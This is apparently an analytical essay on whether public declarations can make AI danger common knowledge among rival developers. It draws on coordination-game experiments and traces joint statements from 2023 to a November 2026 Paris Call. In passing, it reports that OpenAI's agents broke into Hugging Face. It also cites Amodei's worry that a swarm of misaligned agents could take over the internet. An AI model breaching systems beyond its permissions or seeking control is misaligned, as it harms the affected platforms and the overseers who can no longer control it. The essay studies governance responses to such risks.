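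The players chose more sensibly than their low earnings suggest. A player who goes to the office while the colleague is in the canteen incurs the same penalty, so being cautious doesn't protect a player from a colleague's optimism. Given how the others behaved, a player who arrived at 8:40 had roughly a 70 percent chance of finding the colleague in the canteen and was right to go there.

A developer that holds back because its evidence seems too obvious for a rival to have missed may be making the same mistake as the canteen players. If the rival races anyway, the developer that held back does much worse than the rival.

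### Public and private estimates

Economists who test global games have found smaller effects. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, describe a 15-player game based on currency attacks, which succeed only if enough traders join in. Each player chose between a safe option, worth 20 or 50 points, and a risky one. The risky option was worth Y, a random amount between 10 and 90, but only if enough players chose it. Higher values of Y required fewer players. In one version, for example, a Y of 40 required at least ten of the 15. Choosing the risky option, or "attacking", corresponds to restraint in the two-developer game, because it succeeds only if others choose it too.

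In 13 sessions, everyone saw Y. In the other 12, each player saw a private number within 10 points of Y. The participants were 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, who earned an average of 14 to 22 euros depending on the session.

With either kind of information, players chose the risky option once the number they saw was high enough. In the public sessions, their cutoff lay between the one that was best for the group and the higher one predicted by global-game theory. In the version just described, with the safe option at 20, the best cutoff for the group is 20. A player who thinks every possible number of others taking the risky option is equally likely would wait until Y reached 44. Players with public information coordinated faster, took the risky option more often and earned more, but the published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004),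 describes the differences as small.

Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, used a two-player game, which is easier to compare with the two-developer game. Option A pays X whatever the other player does. Option B pays 80 if the other player also chooses B, and nothing otherwise. X is 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 with equal probability. Choosing B makes sense only if the other player has at least an X/80 chance of choosing it too, which is 0.75 when X is 60 and 0.625 when X is 50. The two-developer game requires the same levels of confidence at danger levels of 0.25 and about 0.29, where common knowledge should matter. If each player has only a rough private signal of X, the theory predicts that nobody will choose B.

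In each of 11 sessions, 16 students in Barcelona played 50 rounds with changing partners. In some sessions, Cabrales and colleagues changed the payoffs so that a wrong choice cost 60 percent less but the required confidence stayed the same. The table shows how often players chose B when X, or their signal of it, was at its lowest value.

| Cost of a wrong choice | Both players see X | Each player has a private signal |
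|---|---|---|
| Higher | 62% | 33% |
| Lower | 71% | 73% |

When mistakes were costly, private information roughly halved the rate of cooperation, although there was no significant difference in the first five rounds. After about 30 rounds, players with private signals had almost stopped choosing B, choosing it an average of 12 percent of the time in the final rounds. Their comments suggest that they learned to avoid B from being let down, not from working through the theory. When mistakes were less costly, private signals made no clear difference. Four of the eight groups with private signals settled on A, two settled on B, and two were still mixed at the end.

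### How far do the experiments disagree?

Moving from private to common knowledge raised cooperation by about 70 percentage points in the butcher-and-baker experiments, but Heinemann and colleagues found little difference between private and public information in their currency game. Much of the gap arises because the experiments use "private" differently. A baker with private knowledge has no reason to think the butcher knows anything about the price, whereas a player in the currency game knows that all the others have numbers within 20 points of their own. The player's situation is closer to the bakers' shared knowledge condition, in which half the bakers cooperated even without common knowledge.

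Experimenters also differ in how much they tell participants. Bolander and colleagues point out that the psychologists told participants what the other person knew, while players in the canteen game had to work it out. People may respond sensibly when they are told what someone else knows, yet fail to work it out themselves. Like the canteen players, an AI laboratory with worrying test results has to infer what its rival knows.

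The payoffs matter too, as Cabrales and colleagues showed by making the effect of private information appear and disappear within one game. Heinemann and colleagues also found that cutoffs moved with the payoffs in the direction the theory predicts, but Bolander and colleagues note that attempts to cooperate in the market experiments did not vary with the payoffs. If common knowledge simply gives people permission to cooperate, a public warning would work about as well at a danger of 0.21 as at 0.33. If people weigh the payoffs, the warning would work much better at 0.33, where the required confidence is about 0.5 instead of 0.94. Developers have analysts and a lot of money at stake, so they seem more likely to weigh the payoffs.

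### When private messages did better

Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013), in *You better play 7*, expected common knowledge to work best and found that it did not. Their 90 students in Rome played 13 rounds in changing pairs. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned 6 points plus the lower of the two numbers, minus the amount by which their own number exceeded it. If both players chose 7, they earned 13 points each. If one chose 7 and the other chose 1, the first earned 1 point and the second earned 7.

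After three rounds, most of the students received advice to choose 7, in one of three ways. Some saw it on their own screens and didn't know whether anyone else had seen it. Others also sent it to their partners and got confirmation that their partners had read it, which produced second-level mutual knowledge. For a third group, the experimenter read the advice aloud.

| How players received the advice | Pairs in which both chose 7 |
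|---|---|
| No advice | 13.8% |
| Private screen | 27.3% |
| Messages and confirmations | 52% |
| Read aloud | 28.8% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the experimenter read the public announcement once, while the messages were repeated every round. But the difference appeared in the first round after the advice, when 80 percent of the players who got messages chose 7, compared with 60 percent of those who heard the announcement. A message from a partner may feel like a promise, which an experimenter's announcement does not. Only 18 students heard the announcement. Everyone already knew the payoffs, so the advice drew attention to a good choice without revealing anything new about the game.

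The evidence for announcements is stronger in larger groups. Devetag and colleagues describe an experiment by Chaudhuri and others in which players received advice from people who had played before them. Groups reached the best result only when the experimenter read the advice aloud. When everyone had it on paper, they ended up with the worst result, even though they all knew that the others had it too. In a later experiment, with groups of five whose members changed every round, neither method was enough without a larger bonus for success. This suggests that direct exchanges might work well between two leading AI developers but be a poor substitute for a public statement when several companies have to act together.

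### Uncertainty about the danger itself

So far the uncertainty has been about what other players know, but people can also share the same information and be unsure where the danger begins. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten could exchange proposals and pledges before contributing to a common fund. If the fund fell short of a threshold, a catastrophe would cost every member money. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 units, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200.

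Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe, but groups that knew only that the threshold lay within a wide range almost always failed. Uncertainty about how much the catastrophe would cost made little difference. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) and found that groups often succeeded when it was narrow.

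An invented example shows why it matters whether people know the threshold. Suppose ten people will each lose €20 unless they contribute €100 between them. If everyone gives €10, nobody gains by giving less, because saving up to €10 would cost them €20. Now suppose they know only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from €50 to €150. Within that range, each extra euro lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the person who gives it. Uncertainty about the threshold has turned a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. Common knowledge does not help, because nobody has any information that the others lack.

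Uncertainty about q, the danger level in the two-developer game, is less harmful. If it is common knowledge that the danger is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, the developers face the same game as they would at 0.25, because only the average affects their expected payoffs. The climate problem would return if they had to decide how much to slow down and nobody knew what pace was safe. A developer might then lose more from each small reduction in speed than it gained in safety. Research that reduced uncertainty about the safe pace could help an agreement more than further evidence that a catastrophe would be terrible.

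### From students to companies and states

The small stakes in these experiments are a weakness, but larger stakes would not necessarily produce more cooperation. When Cabrales and colleagues made mistakes more costly, players with private signals ended up cooperating less. The players' experience is harder to allow for, because they needed about 30 rounds to learn not to trust one another, and companies in a race that can end in catastrophe may not get a second round. The early rounds may therefore be a better guide, and in those rounds players with private signals were about as trusting as the others.

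Group size also matters. Heinemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pairs reached the best outcome even in unfavorable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 did so only after they had coordinated well in other versions of the game. The number of frontier developers is between two and 14, and each developer is an organization whose managers, investors and researchers may disagree.

Students also accept the payoffs they are given, so an experiment built as a stag hunt can't show whether the AI race is one. Experimenters can't fully control what players know, either. Cabrales and colleagues suspect that players who all saw the same payoffs were still unsure of one another's attitudes to risk and fairness. If so, the "public" sessions didn't create full common knowledge, and comparing them with private information may understate its effect.

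## What can a public announcement establish?

The loudspeaker in the butcher-and-baker experiments worked because the players had no reason to doubt it. AI developers who hear a public warning may doubt the speaker and one another. Yet an announcement can change what people do even if everyone already knows its content, as the well-known muddy children puzzle shows.

### The muddy children

Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) tell a version of the muddy children puzzle in *Reasoning About Knowledge*. In the three-child case, Alice, Bob and Charlie all have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, which they can all see already. He then asks repeatedly whether any of them knows that their own forehead is muddy, and they answer truthfully and simultaneously. They all say no the first two times and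 yes the third time.

1. If only one child were muddy, that child would see two clean faces and say yes to the first question. Nobody does, so at least two are muddy.
2. If exactly two were muddy, each of them would see only one muddy face, realize that the other must be their own, and say yes to the second question. Nobody does, so all three are muddy.
3. All three say yes to the third question.

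There are eight possible combinations of clean and muddy faces. The father's statement rules out one, the first round of answers rules out three, and the second round rules out three more.

Without the statement, the children would go on saying no forever. Even a lone muddy child would have no reason to say yes, so the answers would reveal nothing. Before their father spoke, all three knew that someone was muddy, and each knew that the others knew it, but they lacked one more level of knowledge. Alice couldn't rule out that she was clean. If she were, Bob would see mud only on Charlie and couldn't rule out that he was clean too, in which case Charlie would see no mud. So until their father spoke in front of them all, Alice didn't know that Bob knew that Charlie knew that someone was muddy.

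Telling each child privately would not have worked. Even if each child had secretly overheard the other conversations, Alice would not know that Bob had heard what their father told Charlie.

The puzzle assumes that the children trust their father and one another's answers, and that Alice knows that Bob knows that Charlie was listening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* add that the speaker must be telling the truth, because otherwise the announcement produces at best common belief. The children also have nothing to gain by misleading one another, which is not true of rival developers.

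### Ceremonies and shared media

The political scientist Michael Chwe thinks societies have many ways of doing what the father does. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) imagines two colleagues on a crowded bus who hear a friend on the sidewalk invite them both for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. They both stay on if neither can tell whether the other heard, but they both get off if they catch each other's eye as the friend shouts.

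Chwe explains public ceremonies in the same way. People in the crowd at a royal procession see that everyone else is watching too, and people in an inward-facing circle can see that the others are paying attention. Similarly, an email with a visible list of recipients shows each of them who else received it, while a blind copy contains the same text but hides who else received it.

Governments can also avoid creating common knowledge. After a rise in the price of bread set off riots in Egypt in 1977, the authorities gradually made the loaves smaller instead. Anyone could notice that their own loaf had shrunk, but they couldn't tell how many others had noticed. A danger from AI that grew a little with each new model might escape public attention in the same way.

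Chwe's statistical evidence comes from television advertising. He looked at 119 brands on three American networks and found that products people prefer to buy when others do, such as computers and beer, were advertised on more popular shows. Their advertisers also paid more per viewer, which fits the idea that they were paying for viewers to know that others were watching. But he chose the categories himself, and 13 of his 18 "social" brands were beers, so the pattern may partly reflect how brewers advertise.

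Chwe's example from Richard Wright's autobiographical novel *Black Boy* is closer to an arms race. A white foreman tells Wright that Harrison, another Black worker, is waiting for him with a knife, and tells Harrison that Wright means to kill him. Neither man is angry, but Harrison carries an open knife until Wright finds him and they talk. Chwe points out that Harrison might have carried the knife even if he had known that Wright wasn't angry, as long as he was unsure whether Wright knew the same about him.

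### What follows from an announcement

Suppose a scientific panel announces to both developers that the danger level is 0.25. Four different things might then become common knowledge:

- that the panel made the announcement;
- that the danger really is 0.25;
- that both developers believe it is;
- that both will restrain.

When the panel publicly announces a danger, only the fact that it made the announcement automatically becomes common knowledge. The danger itself becomes common knowledge only if the panel is right and both developers trust it and know that they both do. People can also coordinate on a false belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge" for this reason.

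A developer can believe the panel and still doubt that its rival does. If each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other has dismissed the panel and still puts the danger at 0.1, neither can reach the 75 percent confidence it needs, so both race even though both believed the warning.

Even if it were common knowledge that both developers believed the panel, each would still have to expect the other to act on that belief.

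### Why rivals can hear the same warning and disagree

Rational developers who discussed a warning openly would end up agreeing about it if they had the same prior, which is the set of probabilities a person holds before receiving any particular information. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people share a prior and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence.

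The proof starts from all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge between the two people. In each of these situations, the first person gives the event the same probability, say 60 percent, so its average probability over all of them is also 60 percent. The same reasoning applies to the second person. Both averages cover the same situations and use the same prior, so they must be equal.

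Aumann gives the example of two people with a coin that may be biased. Both start out thinking every degree of bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can tell what the other saw, and both settle on 1/2.

Two developers can know each other's probability of danger and still disagree, as an adaptation of one of Aumann's examples shows. In this version, four situations are equally likely, and an AI system is dangerous in situations 1 and 4. The true situation is 1. Developer A knows only that it is 1 or 2, so it puts the probability of danger at 1/2. Developer B knows only that it is not 4, so it puts the probability at 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure, but the figures are not common knowledge, because B can't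 rule out situation 3, in which A would be unsure of B's figure.

Now B announces its figure of 1/3. A already knew this, so it stays at 1/2 and announces that. In situation 3, B's announcement would have shown A that the system was safe. A's reply therefore lets B rule out situation 3, and B moves to 1/2 as well. As with the muddy children, announcing something the listener already knew has led to a change of mind.

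The result depends on the shared prior. Aumann credits John Harsanyi with the view that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), Cowen and Hanson explain that the theorem is so powerful because a person's opinion summarizes everything that person knows, so hearing it should remove any disagreement that comes from different information. Yet Aumann acknowledges that people who respect each other often go on disagreeing, and suggests that each may suspect the other of bias. A developer that attributes its rival's optimism to a desire to win will not treat that optimism as evidence.

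Developers with different priors can still disagree about the danger when all the evidence is public. Suppose A and B both think the danger is either 0.1 or 0.4. A gives the higher figure a probability of 50 percent, and B gives it 10 percent. A panel then publishes a finding that is three times as likely if the danger is 0.4 as if it is 0.1. The probability of the higher figure rises to 75 percent for A and 25 percent for B, so the expected danger is now 0.325 for A and 0.175 for B. B's estimate is still below 0.2, so B races, and A races because it knows that B will.

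However, the developers only need common knowledge that both put the danger above 0.2, even if they disagree about how far above. If the finding were nine times as likely at the higher danger as at the lower, A's average would be 0.37 and B's 0.25, and mutual restraint would be an equilibrium.

### Aumann's objection to promises

Developers could also promise each other that they will restrain. Aumann objected in 1990 that such promises reveal nothing in games like this one. At q = 0.25, a developer benefits from its rival's restraint whether it means to restrain (it gets 6 instead of −2.5) or to race (it gets 5 instead of 0.5). It would make the same promise either way, so the promise is no evidence of what it intends. A developer that races gains 6(1 − q) from its rival's restraint, so the objection applies at every danger level short of certain catastrophe.

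Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and do not bind the speaker. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) distinguishes two properties that make such messages credible. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. At 0.25, a promise to restrain is self-committing, because the speaker gets 6 from keeping it and 5 from breaking it once the listener believes it, but it is not self-signaling. At 0.1, it has neither property.

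Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would still do a lot to bring about cooperation. They concede that ignoring all talk is always consistent with rationality, but they think people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

Farrell had argued in 1988 that the order of events matters. He found Aumann's criticism compelling when a player decides what to do before speaking, but thought that a player who speaks first and expects the promise to be believed does better by keeping it. A company that promises restraint after ordering its chips and scheduling its next training run has, in effect, already decided.

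### Promises in experiments

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested these arguments on 252 people in Barcelona, most of them students. In its stag hunt, two players who cooperated earned 90 points each, and two who played safe earned 70 each. If only one cooperated, the safe player earned 80 and the other earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. Cooperating gave a higher expected score only if the partner was likely enough to cooperate, and the minimum probability ranged from two thirds to seven eighths across the versions. In most sessions, one player in each pair sent a written message stating a choice.

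| Game | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises kept | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

When the message came first, promises worked about equally well in all three versions of the stag hunt. When the choice came first, two of the six groups almost always cooperated, two soon stopped cooperating, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. Charness's strictest test could not distinguish these results from those without messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, most senders promised to cooperate and then didn't, so putting a promise in writing was not enough to make people keep it.

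At a danger level of q = 0.25, a promise that people keep 94 percent of the time would give a developer enough confidence to restrain itself. A promise that people keep 57 percent of the time would be enough only at danger levels above about 0.31.

Charness also describes an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton that supports Aumann more strongly. Both players sent messages, and when both had promised to cooperate, they did so only 50 percent of the time. The figure was 96 percent in another game, where a player who chose the safe option earned the same whatever the partner did, and so had no reason to mislead anyone.

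Charness used the payoffs from the first of these games but let only one player send messages, and 84 percent of pairs cooperated. To explain the difference, he suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, or that people may trust handwritten messages more than computer ones. Rival developers would probably both make promises, so the lower figure may be the better guide.

Past behavior can be more persuasive than talk. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2002) compared messages with information about a partner's action in the previous round. Messages worked better in games where theory implies they should be credible, while past actions worked better in games where theory implies messages should not be believed.

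### What makes an announcement informative

A promise of restraint should persuade a developer less if a rival that plans to race would be likely to make it too. Suppose the developer starts with even odds that its rival will show restraint, and a rival that plans to do so always promises it. If a rival that plans to race makes the same promise with probability r, the developer's confidence in restraint after hearing the promise should be 1/(1 + r). Aumann's argument implies that r is 1, which leaves that confidence at 50 percent. It reaches 75 percent only if r is at most one third.

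A developer that means to restrain can distinguish itself from one that means to race by making a large enough sacrifice, such as canceling an order for chips. Suppose the rival will restrain if it sees the sacrifice and will race otherwise. At q = 0.25, without the sacrifice, both race and get 0.5 each. Persuading the rival to restrain is then worth 4.5 to a developer that means to race and 5.5 to one that means to restrain. A sacrifice of 5 would therefore be worthwhile only for the developer that means to restrain, but it would use up most of the benefit.

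A deposit is cheaper, because the developer loses it only if it breaks its promise and races. If the deposit is more than 3, restraint is the developer's best choice whatever its rival does. A rival that also puts the danger at 0.25 then has good reason to show restraint too, but a rival that puts it at 0.1 will race, leaving the developer with a payoff of −2.5.

**Statements against interest.** A developer can benefit from warning that AI is dangerous if the warning might slow a rival down. *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas* describes a similar incentive in games where people contribute to a common fund. Players do best by telling others that contributing is worthwhile, whatever they know themselves, although some people dislike lying. A laboratory that reports its own model's failure in a safety test is more believable, because it may lose customers and attract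 regulators. The report is convincing only if this harm outweighs what the laboratory would gain by slowing its rival.

Vague statements can be more credible than exact ones. Farrell and Rabin describe a model in which a speaker wants to exaggerate, but only a little. The listener can't trust an exact figure, but may be able to trust a choice between "low" and "high", because calling a low figure high would be a bigger exaggeration than the speaker wants.

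Inspections make it harder for a developer that is racing to pass as one that is holding back. If inspectors always clear developers that hold back and catch at least two thirds of those that race, a clean report raises the probability that a developer is holding back from an initial 50 percent to at least 75 percent. Each developer should see both reports and know that the other has seen them, so that each knows the other has been reassured.

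**Simultaneous signature.** When developers sign an agreement together, none of them has to commit first or wait for a confirmation as players do in the electronic mail game. Chwe interprets the public oaths of the French Revolution in a similar way, since the participants could see each other taking them. Farrell and Rabin expect two people who announce the same plan to treat it as an agreement and carry it out. But in their example, a couple is choosing how to spend an evening, and neither gains by misleading the other. Developers can gain by it, and one that means to race will sign too, so a joint signature doesn't reveal what the signatories intend. It is more convincing if the agreement also provides for inspections or deposits.

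## Have joint declarations made AI danger common knowledge?

Since 2023, scientists, company heads and governments have signed a series of joint declarations about advanced AI. A developer can learn far more from them about whether its rivals believe in the danger than about whether those rivals will hold back because of it. By late 2026 everyone in the industry knew that the heads of four leading American laboratories had publicly endorsed slower progress, and knew that the others knew it. But no declaration quantified the danger, and no company promised a specific slower pace.

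### General agreement, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign it.

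The sentence contains no probability and no call to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Amodei, one of the most prominent signatories, thus believed in the danger but saw little reason to slow down, so a rival who took his signature as a sign of restraint would have been wrong.

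The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, acknowledging that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to study the risks together, but each kept the right to set its own policy.

Fifteen months later, much of this agreement was missing from the summit in Paris. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China, signed a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* notes that the text contains nothing concrete about safety and quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's complaint that it ignored what governments had agreed at Bletchley. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, speakers on security threats had to present their work in nearby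 hotels. A government that had taken Bletchley as proof of shared concern now had reason to wonder whether other governments were still concerned.

The Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, published the strongest of these statements in October 2025. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed, as did public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not. Demanding statements like this one attract mostly people with no control over the race, while those who do control it sign milder statements that commit them to very little.

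### How the International AI Safety Report treats disagreement

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. China, the United Kingdom and the European Union backed it, but the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined.

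The experts set out what the evidence supports, describe where specialists differ, and leave policy to governments. They do not vote on a probability of catastrophe or average their estimates. The second edition found that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. That assessment came before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

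This reports a divided field fairly, but it makes the division public along with the danger. In the two-developer game, restraint requires common knowledge that both developers put the danger above 0.2. A developer that puts it at 0.1 and one that puts it at 0.4 can both cite the report in support, and each knows the other can.

A floor on a panel's estimates of the danger would help more than an average. Suppose two panels both have an average estimate of 0.25. On the first, every estimate lies between 0.22 and 0.28. On the second, half the members say 0.05 and half say 0.45. A developer would find it hard to defend an estimate below 0.2 after hearing from the first panel. After hearing from the second, it could side with the optimists, and its rival would have to allow for that.

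### Pacing the Frontier

The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July work at the companies that are racing. The list included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the startup Thinking Machines when it had 1,171 names. A later copy has 1,386, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that AI capabilities would then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need the option to buy time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to use those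 tools yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms" as automated research speeds up progress. He also wanted laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. The claim he hoped to make common knowledge is weaker than "AI is dangerous enough to stop racing". Someone who today puts the danger at 0.1 and would race can still agree that a mechanism may be needed later.

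The form of the statement suits Schulman's purpose because a researcher at OpenAI can see which people at Anthropic have signed and knows that they can see the OpenAI names too. Before July, a researcher who worried about the pace might have wondered how many people at rival companies felt the same way. Afterward, they could check a public list of signatories.

The list is less informative about what the companies will do, because signatories' comments are personal and don't necessarily represent their employers. Semafor reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the petition as companies, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that superintelligence should not be restricted to a few institutions. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the petition, but a rival trying to predict Meta's behavior would have to give more weight to Zuckerberg, who runs the company.

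Announcing that nobody will slow down alone also carries a risk. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If every developer reads this and believes it, each becomes more confident that the others will race until someone builds a mechanism. At q = 0.25, that belief is enough to keep them all racing. But the same comment calls for coordination, and if enough people at each company share that wish, they have learned that they are in a stag hunt. The statement can raise or lower a developer's confidence in its rivals, depending on how soon the developer expects a mechanism to exist. Sutskever added that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that a bad version could make things worse.

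### September 12, 2026

Over the summer the heads of the laboratories agreed that governments should regulate the most powerful models, but they wanted different regulators. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Amodei favored a federal agency that could block a release. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under government oversight that would start with voluntary reviews, and Altman wanted an international forum modeled on the nuclear inspectorate.

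OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then went further than his company had. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. But he also saw a strong argument for training smarter models quickly, because defenders will need them against other AI, though he didn't think this excused recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). A rival could still reasonably conclude that OpenAI believed in the danger but might keep going anyway.

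Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, September 12. He argued for slowing the growth of capabilities because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the Hugging Face breach had convinced him that a more capable swarm of similarly misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

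Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the replies arrived over the next nine hours. The table also includes what Altman said by the following Monday.

| Who | What he said about slowing down | What he committed his company to |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies must slow the growth of capabilities | Giving outside evaluators employee-like access |
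| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing in his post |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We need to pace the frontier" | The same access for evaluators, safety cases before major training runs, no stock market listing this year |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but the details need work | Nothing in his post |

All four endorsed a slower pace without specifying how slow it should be. In Amodei's plan, Anthropic takes only the first step alone. The second step, which includes limits on the rate of progress, requires the other companies in democratic countries to take part, and the third requires agreement with authoritarian governments. Musk endorsed a 3,800-word essay in three words, without indicating which parts he supported. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, did not settle any of the practical details.

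Altman's commitments are the easiest to overstate. In the words quoted in *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), he says only that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to begin "the work of providing this confidence", but Constantin reports that OpenAI will start slowing AI development without waiting for Congress. The main change Altman described is that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the risks are under control, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. A weak argument could delay a run, but Altman named no test that would make OpenAI wait, and he stressed that pacing does not mean stopping.

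The exchange was still a better source of common knowledge than anything before it. Musk, Altman and Hassabis answered Amodei's essay in public on the day he published it, so each of the four could be sure that the others had seen what he wrote. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver to let competitors discuss safety without legal risk. Without one, public posts may be the safest way for them to share their views. Such posts also reach every competitor at once, unlike private talks between two executives.

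The posts made it common knowledge that each leader said he favored slowing down together. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If assurance would be enough, they are in a stag hunt, and the leaders have told each other so in the posts. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, each leader would say the same thing and then race.

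Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead their Chinese rivals, because beyond that, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. For example, if the lead were six months of progress and the Americans dropped to half their rivals' speed, the lead would be gone in a year. Amodei also writes that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave alignment research "even an extra year or two". Unless the lead is that long, restraint among American companies can't provide that much time, and the plan depends on its third step.

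He seems to recognize this. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he set out several possible agreements with rival governments, beginning with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. If he is right, a country gains less than it seems by racing while its rivals hold back, and restraint could be stable at a lower level of danger.

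### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and AI companies to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. A public declaration should at least make clear who signed it, but two published accounts differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

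The text is more explicit about the danger than the one from 2025. Its signatories name misalignment and loss of control among the risks they want to manage. The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to set up ways to shut models down, including during training. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which could give every developer the same evidence at the same time. Both groups also commit to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but in the details they only recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

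They do not promise to slow down. The text's only requirement about pace is that evaluation keep up with advances in the models.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Stanciuc reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks. SpaceXAI is on neither list. So only two of the four laboratories whose leaders had agreed in September signed a joint text in November.

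Missing signatures matter more when there are many developers. Suppose there are four, a single racer removes the benefit of restraint for everyone, and the payoffs are otherwise the same as in the two-developer game at q = 0.25. A developer that is 90 percent sure of each of its three rivals is only 73 percent sure of all three. It needs to be 75 percent sure to hold back, so it races. In a group this size, doubt about one company can cancel the benefit of the others' signatures.

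But refusing to sign doesn't prove that a government or company means to race. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that in 2025 the British government thought the declaration was too vague and neglected national security. In 2026 Britain signed a text that dealt with security at length. China signed in 2025 but not in 2026, and the United States signed neither.

### Signals from China

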